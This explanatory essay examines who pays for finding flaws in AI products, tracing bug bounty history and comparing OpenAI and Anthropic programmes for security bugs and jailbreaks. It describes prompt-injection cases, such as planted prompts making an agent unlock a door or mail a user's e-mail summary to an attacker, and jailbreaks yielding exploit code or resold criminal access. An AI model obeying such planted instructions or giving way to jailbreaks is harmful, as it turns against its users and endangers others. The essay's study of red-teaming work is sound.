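# Who should pay to find flaws in AI products: bug bounties, paid testing and volunteer jailbreaking

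## How are AI products tested for flaws, and by whom?

AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. Like other software, these products reach the public with flaws. A flaw may let an intruder into a customer's account, or let a user get instructions that the company didn't want the product to give. The people who look for flaws include company employees, specialists on contract, government scientists, contest entrants, people seeking advertised rewards, and unpaid volunteers. People disagree about who should pay for this work. Software companies and the people who break their products had much the same argument well before chatbots existed.

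### Basic terms

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, counts unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse among the flaws of an AI system.

Much red teaming of AI tests safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging prompts that gets past those safeguards and obtains output the model should refuse to give. Some jailbreaks have trivial effects, such as making a chatbot swear at the user when it was trained to stay polite. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, lists rude language among the results it will not pay for.

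A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works across a wide range of harmful requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, though experts needed more and more time to find them in some models.

Some companies also protect their models with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design with two. The input classifier screens what the user types and can catch attempts to fool the output classifier, which screens the model's answer as it appears. The developers train both on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, so they can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and retraining.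 An attacker has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's own training.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the instructions make the system act against its user's wishes. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may treat a planted sentence as an instruction. NIST uses the term more broadly, for any attack that exploits this mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls attacks that use planted material "indirect".

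### Three kinds of flaw

A conventional security bug is a flaw in the ordinary code around the model, such as the login page, the payment system or the interface that other programs connect to. An outsider who exploits it might read another user's conversations or run up charges on their account. Engineers can usually find the faulty code, fix it and check that the attack no longer works.

AI agents, which can browse, send messages and operate devices as well as answer questions, pose a different problem because prompt injection can make them act against their own users. Google's list of flaws that qualify for a reward, as summarised in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, includes a planted prompt that makes a Google Home device unlock a door, and another that summarises all of a person's e-mail and sends the summary to the attacker. The victim only has to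 let the agent read the prompt. Models respond differently from one attempt to the next, so the same prompt may not always work, and OpenAI accepts a report only if the hijack succeeds at least half the time.

When a model produces forbidden content, the user is the attacker, and any harm comes later, to other people, if the user acts on the output. Nobody has broken into an account, and the servers run as designed. The weakness is in what the model has learned, and there may be no faulty line of code to fix.

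Companies sort incoming reports by the type of flaw. OpenAI has one bug bounty for security bugs, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. In March 2026 it opened a second bounty for hijacked agents and other kinds of abuse, which excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs complaints about content to the feedback tool inside the product instead of the reward programme. Sorting takes some judgement, and OpenAI's teams may move a report from one bounty to the other after reading it.

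### Who pays, who chooses and who owns the result

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish pre-release red teaming, which some companies do with their own staff and experts they choose, from independent testing of products already in public use. Several arrangements fall between these two. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated advanced models since November 2023 and works with developers to improve their safeguards. OpenAI's private campaigns, which researchers apply to join, have covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The group AI Village holds events where many independent researchers attack models together. The table lists the usual terms, though individual contracts and contest rules differ.

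| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the target | Who owns the result | When in the product's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | The company, in salaries | The company | The company | Before and after release |
| Contracted specialists | The company, by fee | The company | Usually the company, under the contract | Often before release |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access it has | The institute, which shares findings with the developer and publishes some | Before and after release |
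| Invited bounties | The company, per accepted finding | The company, often a single type of harm | Usually the company, under confidentiality terms | Around or after release |
| Public bounties | The company, per accepted finding | The company, in published rules | Depends on the rules; the company often controls publication | Usually after release |
| Prize contests | The sponsor | The organiser | Depends on the contest rules | Before or after release |
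| Volunteers | Nobody; the tester bears the cost | The tester | The tester, subject to the product's terms of use | After release |

In most of these arrangements, whoever pays also decides what to test. Volunteers choose for themselves, so they can look for flaws where a company hasn't thought to look or would rather not look. But they can't start until the product is on the market, when a flaw may already be causing harm.

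Even public bounties differ a good deal in who controls the publication of flaws. Chris Evans, who led security for Google's Chrome browser, said in *Uprising in the Valley* (Fisher, 2021) that Chrome's bounty did not restrict publication and that Google encouraged finders to write up interesting cases. OpenAI's first bounty required finders to keep the details confidential until its security team agreed to release them (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*).

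### From free reports to bounties

Bounties came to AI from ordinary software, where they caught on slowly. In 1983 the firm Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, according to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of the trade. In October 1995 Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. The news item *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995) describes prizes that varied with the importance of the bug and went to the first person to report it. The next well-known offer was $500 for each critical security bug, in Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004).

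Mozilla's offer to pay for security bugs caused an argument inside the organisation, which had relied on unpaid contributors to build its software. Lucas Adamski, its director of security engineering, recalled colleagues asking why someone who found a security bug should get money when someone who wrote a new feature got none. He told Decipher that one difference was that a black market for bugs already existed, whereas nobody was buying unsolicited features. Legal brokers such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative also bought flaws from researchers and passed them on to the software makers, and iDefense gave its own paying customers early notice.

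In 2009, Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* described finding and reporting software flaws as almost always unpaid, done on the side by people with day jobs or as advertising by security firms. In return, researchers usually got a credit in the software maker's announcement. Charlie Miller, who won the hacking contest Pwn2Own four times, told Decipher that one year he prepared two ways of breaking into Apple's Safari browser, then learned that the rules allowed him to win only once. He saw nothing to gain from reporting the spare one to Apple, so he kept it and won with it the following year, leaving Safari's users exposed in the meantime.

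In March 2009, Miller spoke on stage at the CanSecWest security conference while fellow researchers Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign that read "No More Free Bugs". In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) urged other researchers to stop giving their work away, because companies would never value it while it was free. He had already pointed out, in remarks that SensePost reproduced in *Like deja-vu (all over again)*, that Apple paid its own employees to do the same job. Dai Zovi argued that researchers who reported flaws risked threats or lawsuits, with no promise of protection from the company. He also thought that software makers who "freeload" on researchers were letting down their paying customers, and that having to pay for bugs would make these companies take more care before shipping.

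The campaign had critics. Kaplan's *Software bug researchers hunt green* quotes Christopher Budd of Microsoft, who responded that public credit could bring a researcher more business. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Damballa said that companies already spent plenty on finding flaws, and that researchers who wanted real money should sell their time by the hour or the day. He knew some who earned up to $300,000 a year that way. A researcher at SophosLabs objected to the withholding itself and accused Miller of being cavalier about the safety of other people's data.

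Miller later judged that the campaign "didn't really work". Many researchers stopped reporting flaws, he told Decipher, but outsiders cannot measure how secure a product is and see only how often its maker releases fixes. With fewer reports, companies had fewer fixes to make, and their software looked safer. A strike usually hurts an employer because the work visibly stops, but this one saved companies trouble and left their customers at risk.

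Companies had their own reasons to start paying for bug reports. Google offered $1,337 per security bug in Chrome in 2010, and Facebook followed. Alex Rice, who worked on security at Facebook, told Fisher that the company had hired outside firms to run one test a week for a year, which found about 80 flaws. Facebook's bounty opened on a Friday and had brought in about 300 confirmed flaws by Monday morning. Rice later co-founded HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, so he has an interest in the comparison, and he gives no breakdown by severity. Even so, the bounty hunters found several times as many flaws in a weekend as the hired firms had found in a year, in a product those firms had just tested.

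Microsoft held out longest of the three. One of its executives said publicly in 2008 that the company would never pay for information about flaws as long as he worked there. Katie Moussouris, who eventually set up its programme, explains in Luta Security's *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023) that the company resisted because researchers were already sending in several hundred thousand reports a year for free. She calculated that paying $5,000 for every bug in its main products would cost Microsoft less than $1.9 million, which was less than the cost of a single emergency repair. This did not persuade her superiors, but they changed their minds when she could show that more flaws in the Internet Explorer browser were arriving through brokers than directly from researchers. One broker, the Zero Day Initiative, charged Microsoft nothing but made the details public after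 120 days.

Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (June 2013) announced the company's first cash payments for flaws: up to $100,000 for a new technique for defeating the protections in Windows, up to $50,000 for an accompanying idea for defence, and up to $11,000 for a critical flaw in the test version of Internet Explorer 11. The browser offer ran for 30 days and produced eighteen reports of medium to high severity for under $28,000 in total. On Moussouris's account, Microsoft paid to hear about flaws early and without someone else's deadline, after the complaint that researchers deserved a wage had not been enough to persuade it.

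### OpenAI's bounty of April 2023

When ChatGPT appeared, bug bounties were already routine in the software industry, and some researchers expected OpenAI to offer one. Gal Nagli, who hunted bugs through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, offered on Twitter to help OpenAI find more flaws if it set up a paid programme, according to SC Media. OpenAI launched one on 11 April 2023, with Bugcrowd handling the reports and payments (OpenAI, 2023). Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones.

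The offer covered faults in logins and permissions, payments, plug-ins and the interfaces other programs use. Pringle counted 14 accepted flaws and more than 500 registered hunters within about a day. The average reward was $1,287.50, but most rewards were between $200 and $300, and one payment of $6,500 made up much of the total.

OpenAI's bug bounty program paid nothing for jailbreaks. Its rules, which BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduced, listed them first among the excluded safety issues, along with getting the model to explain "how to do bad things" or to write malicious code. OpenAI's stated reason was that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A problem with the model's output could qualify only if it also had a security effect that someone could verify directly.

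TechTarget noted that researchers had recently been finding ways around ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI's rules asked anyone who found one to report it on a separate form. The company's researchers would use these reports to "improve the model", but OpenAI would not pay the people who sent them.

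## Is volunteer jailbreaking unpaid work for AI companies?

In 2023 OpenAI asked people to send it their jailbreaks and said it would not pay for them. Critics of this practice say companies are getting work for nothing. The media scholars Louisa Bartolo and Dominique Carlon and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made this case in *We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws*, a Fast Company Middle East opinion piece published soon after OpenAI began recruiting a network of paid outside testers. They wrote that social media posts about misbehaving chatbots are "free labor" for the companies. A developer that sees a jailbreak online can adjust its safeguards to resist it, and screenshots of offensive answers show the developer what it must change to convince customers that the product is safe.

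Bartolo, Carlon and Giansiracusa saw relying on volunteer jailbreakers as an old habit of the technology industry, which releases flawed products and leaves the public to deal with the flaws. They did not object to unpaid work on Wikipedia, where volunteers believe in a non-profit project, but thought a company selling a product should pay the people who make it safer. They also wanted companies to publish the results. A company can ignore what its own staff find, and OpenAI's paid testers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so paying testers would not be enough to ensure that the public learned what was wrong with a product.

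Labour scholars have raised similar concerns. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teaming with content moderation, the job of reviewing social media posts and removing those that break the rules. Social media companies depended on moderators for years while the public knew little about their working conditions. Gillespie and his colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, write that AI companies sometimes reward outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". (API credits are free use of a model through its programming interface.) Their essay draws on earlier research into related kinds of work and doesn't estimate how many testers go unpaid.

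### The argument step by step

The free-labour argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Volunteers' findings have value to the company.
2. The company uses those findings to improve its product.
3. Without the volunteers, the company would have to pay for the findings.
4. The volunteers receive no fair return.
5. Therefore, the company shifts part of its cost of production onto the volunteers.

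Premises 1 and 2 do not support the conclusion by themselves. A restaurant may improve a dish because a customer complained, but few people would think it owes the customer a wage. Premise 3 is meant to show that volunteers save the company money, and premise 4 that they give something up to do so.

The argument also tends to group together people in different positions. A hobbyist may post a funny screenshot and forget about it. A researcher may document a jailbreak carefully and report it to the company in private. Someone else may enter the company's own programme, knowing it is unpaid.

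### Do companies value the findings and use them?

Some companies already pay for jailbreaks, which is good evidence that jailbreaks can be valuable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long challenge in February 2025 in which 339 people tried to get past its safeguards. It paid $55,000 to four teams, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan announced a contest with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

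A jailbreak can also seriously harm a company if someone else finds it first. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes a jailbreak that Amazon found in Anthropic's model Fable 5. The jailbreak became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. It let the model write "proofs of concept", which demonstrate that an attacker could exploit a software flaw. Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's bounty programme, read Amazon's findings and said that they involved prompts for defensive security work and no mass exploitation of the model. Amazon is not a volunteer, but Anthropic would presumably have liked to hear about the problem earlier, however dangerous it was.

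Much of what volunteers post is worth far less. When Charlie Miller spoke of researchers' "hard work" during the No More Free Bugs campaign, Krahmer (2009), who worked at the Linux company SUSE, replied on the same mailing list, "Are you kidding?" He said he saw dozens of unimportant bugs and advisories every day. Some described things he had found in his own audits and discarded because he thought nobody would be interested in them, let alone pay for them.

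Jailbreakers also repeat each other's work. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, many of whom took inspiration from other people's prompts. One described a group of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who adopted each other's ideas and kept reworking them. A company gains little from another version of a jailbreak it already knows, and many posts therefore don't count as unpaid work for it. This objection doesn't apply to the first person to find a jailbreak, who is usually the only one a bounty would pay.

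Apart from OpenAI's promise to use what volunteers find, there is some evidence that companies do so. Inie and colleagues found that a few enthusiasts' collections of jailbreaks had become a resource for developers, who urgently needed red teamers. A professional on one team told them that the team had first tried an academic attack method, then started over and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months".

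The interviews date from December 2022 and January 2023, when companies barely had formal red teams for language models. Companies may depend less on Twitter now that they employ specialists. It is also hard to trace a particular fix to a particular volunteer. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teaming uncovers get fixed. They make a similar point about ChatGPT's "thumbs down" button, which doesn't show users how, or whether, their complaints reach the designers. Premise 2 is therefore true of some findings, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

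### Would companies otherwise have to pay?

Security researchers argued over the third premise in 2009. Miller (2009) wondered whether software makers would start paying, or even care, if nobody reported any bugs for a year. Joanna Rutkowska, who ran her own security firm, doubted it, replying, "I see no incentive on their side" (Rutkowska 2009). She thought some firms, such as antivirus makers, might see things differently if half of the silent researchers turned to crime.

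What happened next mostly supports her. Withheld reports only made software look safer, and competition from brokers eventually persuaded Microsoft to pay.

A company facing a similar strike by jailbreakers might also accept knowing less about its product's flaws. Public jailbreaks embarrass the company, so if volunteers stopped posting them, it would lose information but also some of the pressure to improve its safeguards. The danger would remain, because other people have reasons to look for jailbreaks. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd describes a subscription service for cybercriminals that resold jailbroken access to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok in 2026. Without volunteers' posts, companies might learn of more jailbreaks only after they had caused damage.

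Companies also reply that they already spend money on testing. Axios reported that before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had its own teams and outside security researchers look for jailbreaks and other flaws. People still got past the model's restrictions on cyberattacks within days, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Anthropic had said that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that it aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce. If it already expected jailbreaks, it learned little from the news that one existed, though the details may still have been useful if the paid testers had missed them.

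Bartolo, Carlon and Giansiracusa answer this reply better by pointing out that people can type so many different things into a chatbot that no single team could try them all. Their example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist whose conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended with the chatbot begging him to leave his wife, behaviour that Microsoft's own testers had missed. A company would need to hire many more people to match what millions of curious users do for nothing.

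This supports a weaker version of premise 3. A company would have to pay more to get the same coverage without volunteers, but it might prefer less coverage. The weaker premise is enough to show that volunteers give the company something it would otherwise have to pay to get. It does not show that their work reduces the company's actual spending, which is what shifting a cost onto them would normally mean.

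What a company spends on staff or on other kinds of flaw does not settle what it owes volunteers. OpenAI raised its top reward for security bugs to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026), but someone who sends it a jailbreak may still get nothing. Outsiders who found flaws in ordinary software also complained about not being paid, as Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) reported.

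### Why people jailbreak without pay

The usual reply to premise 4 is that volunteers already get what they want. Inie and colleagues provide the best evidence of what volunteers want. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. Their interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, students and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it or were curious. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another would start with an idle question and find that an hour or two had passed.

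Many interviewees were also worried about what AI could do. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the technology under control, and that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Others hoped to warn developers against building products that prompt injection could break. Some wanted attention, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. Several had professional reasons, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

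The findings are limited because the researchers looked for people who shared their results openly and relied on what those people said about themselves. Someone who jailbreaks a model to obtain forbidden content, or to sell it, would have little reason to join the online discussion or agree to an interview. Such people want the flaw to stay open, so they are not testing for the company, even if it later learns from them.

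Enjoyment explains why people jailbreak chatbots without pay, but it does not make the arrangement fair. Plenty of people enjoy their jobs and still expect a salary. Enjoyment matters more when nobody asked for the work and the person would have done it anyway. Most of the interviewees who were not professional red teamers spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. If someone spends an afternoon making a chatbot say absurd things and posts the results for friends, the company has taken nothing from them, even if an engineer reads the post.

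Volunteers can gain status and career prospects, but these depend on luck. Of two equally good posts, one may reach a large audience and lead to a job while the other goes unnoticed. Even modest payments can matter to volunteers. Matthew Murphy sold about a dozen software flaws to the broker iDefense while he was in high school. He told Redmond Magazine that the few hundred dollars he got for each could not replace a full-time job, but the money did buy his parents a new computer.

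People with political motives may not want to help the company. Some critics of AI companies think free reports make a product look safer than it is, because they expect the developer to patch each jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. They would rather keep their methods secret and show only that the safeguards failed. Others care most about sharing what they learn. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* summarises a podcast interview in which Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who turned down Anthropic's challenge, and his collaborator John V emphasise open data. A cash prize with a confidentiality agreement would not suit someone who wants to publish.

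Many volunteers never report their findings to the company. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised record of their prompts or results, and the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots, blogs and private chat groups. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* observes that many people look for flaws in released models and share them on Twitter, and it calls for better incentives to find them. A company that wants to learn from this material still has to find it, repeat the attack and work out what went wrong. This weakens the case for paying everyone who posts, but not for paying people who send a usable report.

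### Is there a duty to report for free?

*Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) describes security researchers who rejected the demand for payment. They held that researchers were morally obliged to give companies the details of flaws for free, because this was best for everyone involved. The argument has some force when a jailbreak is dangerous. A person who knows how to get past the safeguards against biological weapons should probably tell the developer, even if the developer pays nothing.

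But a duty to report a known flaw does not imply a duty to look for flaws. A passer-by who notices a gas leak ought to call the gas company, but has no obligation to spend weekends inspecting pipes. Tinnes (2009) quotes Miller as saying that he favoured responsible disclosure and simply wanted companies to reward the people who did it. Miller also argued that rewards would lead more researchers to look for flaws, which would benefit the public. That is a reason to pay even if volunteers have no complaint about unfairness.

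Julien Tinnes replied that researchers would get rewards in an ideal world, but so would people who found other kinds of bug. His comparison is a problem for the free-labour argument, which seems to apply to every customer who reports a broken button. Lucas Adamski at Mozilla answered that security bugs already had a market. That is also true of at least some jailbreaks, which now have buyers in contests and among criminals. A market price shows that a finding has value, but that alone does not mean that someone who gave the finding away is owed payment.

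### The psychological cost of testing

Testing can distress volunteers as well as take up their time. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had tested AI systems, described a "deep emotional toll" in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 and said they would long remember the image of a dead face from their work. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues quote them at the start of *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of red teamers.

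Pendse and his co-authors call red teaming "interactional labor". A content moderator looks at disturbing material that other people have made, whereas a red teamer has to imagine being a harasser or a terrorist, coax the material out of the model, record it and start again. This may cause moral injury, the guilt or shame that follows doing or witnessing something that violates one's deeply held beliefs. Red teamers have also reported poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, according to the paper.

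People may feel the distress even when they know the other party is a machine. The paper cites an experiment in which people gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she answered wrongly. They knew she was not real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when they communicated with her only through text, which is closer to using a chatbot.

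There is little evidence about red teamers themselves. Pendse and colleagues rely largely on comparisons with other jobs, including slaughterhouse work and war photography, and they acknowledge that the testers in one Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal, says that few researchers, if any, had studied red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hide it. The evidence of harm it cites comes from content moderators and crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Zhang, Milton and colleagues expect the hazards to vary with the working arrangements. The hazards must also vary with the subject, since testing whether a chatbot will help to exploit children might distress a tester, while making it swear is unlikely to.

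Volunteers have less protection than employees when testing causes harm. Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its account of its work with outside red teamers, recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A person who jailbreaks ChatGPT alone gets none of these from OpenAI. At organised events, support depends on the organisers. Therapists were on call at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, where more than 2,000 volunteers tested language models. Gillespie and colleagues warn against concluding that such an event was safe because nobody used the therapists, since stigma may stop people from asking for help, or they may not realise they need it.

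On the other hand, a volunteer can stop at any time, while an employee may not be free to refuse an unpleasant assignment. Gillespie and his co-authors also think that the informal communities where red teamers swap methods can support them, especially if they do not want to expose friends or family to what they have seen. The psychological strain strengthens premise 4 for people who test for serious harms over long periods, but it adds little to the claims of someone who plays with a chatbot for an hour.

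### Hobbyists, researchers and entrants in unpaid programmes

The free-labour argument is weakest for the hobbyist who posts a jailbreak. The company did not ask for the post, may never see it and may already know about the flaw. The hobbyist has usually had some fun and perhaps some attention. If the post leads to a repair, the company has been lucky and might reasonably thank or credit the hobbyist, but it is hard to see why it would owe them wages.

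Filing a careful report is much closer to a job. Claru's *LLM Jailbreak Red Teamer* (2026), a job advertisement, offers $55 to $100 an hour to people who find jailbreaks and document what worked, what the model produced and why the answer broke the rules. A researcher who sends a company all of this without pay has done the same tasks. If the report describes a new flaw and the company uses it, premises 1 and 2 hold, and being named in an announcement may be a small return for several days' work. The company can still say that it never commissioned the research, but this is less convincing if it has published a form asking for such reports.

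The argument is strongest for entrants in a company's own unpaid programme, because the company has asked for the work and decided what should be tested. Anthropic, for instance, has invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through an unpaid programme on HackerOne. Entrants know the terms and can stay away, but their consent does not show that the company couldn't pay or that the exchange is fair. Anthropic also runs a separate bounty for jailbreaks, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. One jailbreak could therefore earn a tester money while another would only be reviewed, though both would help Anthropic protect its models.

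Events like the one at DEF CON fall somewhere in between. The organisers have to negotiate access with the companies and, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, rely on the companies' goodwill for anything to come of the results. Volunteers may be working for the public as much as for the companies. They may also be learning, and the DEF CON organisers made a point of admitting novices who could not program. Even so, participating companies get their products tested by a wider range of people than they usually employ.

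### Should companies officially accept jailbreaking?

Besides money, volunteers could receive official approval for their work. Jailbreaking often breaks a product's terms of use, even when the tester is careful. Some people concerned about AI safety propose letting registered users try things that the terms normally forbid. Registration should discourage misuse. An independent organisation might run the testing platform and publish the results after removing anything dangerous.

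Companies would also say in advance what their models will never do, and would include some harmless things for testers to try to make the models do. For example, a company might declare that its model will never write a story about Victorian England. A tester who got the model to write one would show that the company could not control it, without having to produce racist jokes or instructions for a crime. Testers who wanted to measure the company's control but not help it patch individual jailbreaks could keep their methods secret.

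A company could cheat on a harmless promise by adding a simple filter for anything Victorian while leaving its other safeguards as weak as before. Critics also object that useful security work starts from real threats, and that testers would be working on an invented one. Supporters reply that a company that can reliably stop one kind of output is better able to stop others. That is plausible only if the harmless output is about as hard to block as the dangerous ones, and if the company puts no more effort into blocking it than the others.

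Official acceptance would give volunteers recognition and some protection from bans, but not pay. It would also weaken one of the companies' better replies to the free-labour argument, because a company that registers jailbreakers and gives them targets can no longer say it never asked for their work.

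## How do bug bounties for AI systems work, and what do they pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to jailbreak their models, but only those they have accepted into private bounties. Their public bounties pay for other flaws, such as security bugs, and exclude jailbreaks. A tester has to choose the right programme before starting, because the same jailbreak might earn $50,000 in one and nothing in another.

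### The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's oldest bounty, opened in 2023, covers security bugs. Since November 2026, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000, according to Pogorelec. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The maximum was already $100,000 in the spring, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, but ordinary rewards have risen. OpenAI sets a reward range for each level of severity, and the midpoints for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average.

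The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 pays much less, up to $7,500, SecurityWeek reported. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways of evading bans and other account restrictions. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it could take a specific step to fix them.

OpenAI's third programme pays for universal jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information out of its models. It began as a series of temporary contests. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

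Anthropic runs a general bounty on HackerOne for security bugs in its code and infrastructure. In May 2026, it closed an older disclosure programme that did not promise payment and sent researchers to the bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has a separate model safety bounty for universal jailbreaks. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024, when Anthropic tested an unreleased set of safeguards, and $25,000 in the 2025 round announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It is now $35,000.

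Anthropic's newest programme covers cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported the plan at the start of July, when the US government lifted its restrictions on the model. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, described the programme as open to anyone and requiring no non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but still unpaid.

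| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Who may enter | Confidentiality | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security bugs | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public | Finder waits for OpenAI's permission to publish | OpenAI, starting from Bugcrowd's severity scale |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, evasion of account restrictions | $7,500 | The public | No NDA mentioned at launch | OpenAI |
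| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA | OpenAI, using a fixed set of questions |
| Anthropic general bounty | Security bugs | No maximum in the rules | The public, with exceptions for US sanctions | Finder waits for Anthropic's written confirmation | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA | Anthropic, using an internal rubric |
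| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None as of August 2026 | Anyone | No NDA; finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Getting in

Almost anyone can send a report to a public bounty, though the program may set conditions. Under the rules that Anthropic posted on HackerOne in May 2026, testers must open their accounts with a HackerOne e-mail address and label their traffic with their HackerOne name, which helps Anthropic check their reports. People who are on US sanctions lists or live in a country under US sanctions cannot take part.

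Companies choose the testers for their private bounties. Applicants to OpenAI's biological programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and invites successful applicants through HackerOne. It gives them free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers, and shares the harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. A tester outside the programme would have to pay for access and guess what Anthropic counts as harmful.

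### What the rules cover

The company alone decides which flaws qualify, and some of its decisions are hard to guess without reading the rules closely. For example, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the same computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on and pays nothing for reports of it, though a tester could reasonably see it as a security hole.

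The two companies also treat new features differently. Anthropic classes flaws in a preview or test version as "non-core", a lower category, for the first month after release. OpenAI plans short campaigns that pay people extra to test newly launched features. OpenAI's approach seems more likely to attract testers when a feature has had the least use, while Anthropic's avoids paying full price for flaws in a product it has labelled unfinished.

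Jailbreak bounties are narrower still. To win the $25,000 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a tester had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biological questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation, and only the first person to succeed would get the full reward. The contest covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had set ten questions and offered another $10,000 to the first team to get them all answered using several prompts. In both contests, OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award for partial success.

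### From testing to submission

If a tester finds a flaw in Anthropic's website that exposes another customer's files, Anthropic's rules allow her to exploit it only as far as needed to prove that it exists. She must not download or keep the files, and she must say in her report if she has seen any by accident. A 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules required testers in the same position to stop immediately, send a report and delete every copy.

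A researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic must include the steps that lead to it and a working demonstration. Each report should cover one flaw, unless it takes several together to show the danger. The researcher cannot make payment a condition of disclosing the flaw. Submitting a report also gives Anthropic full rights to use its contents for repairs and to share them with other companies where needed.

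People in Anthropic's model safety bounty give up more. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share or publish everything they submit, including to develop its models, and owes them nothing further.

To earn the top reward in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a report must include clear recommendations for a fix or other protection, according to SecurityWeek. In security bounties, the company usually works this out itself. Outsiders may find it difficult because they can see what a hijacked agent did but not how OpenAI built it.

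### Triage and duplicates

Triage means sorting reports to decide which are real, new and serious. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each submission within three business days.

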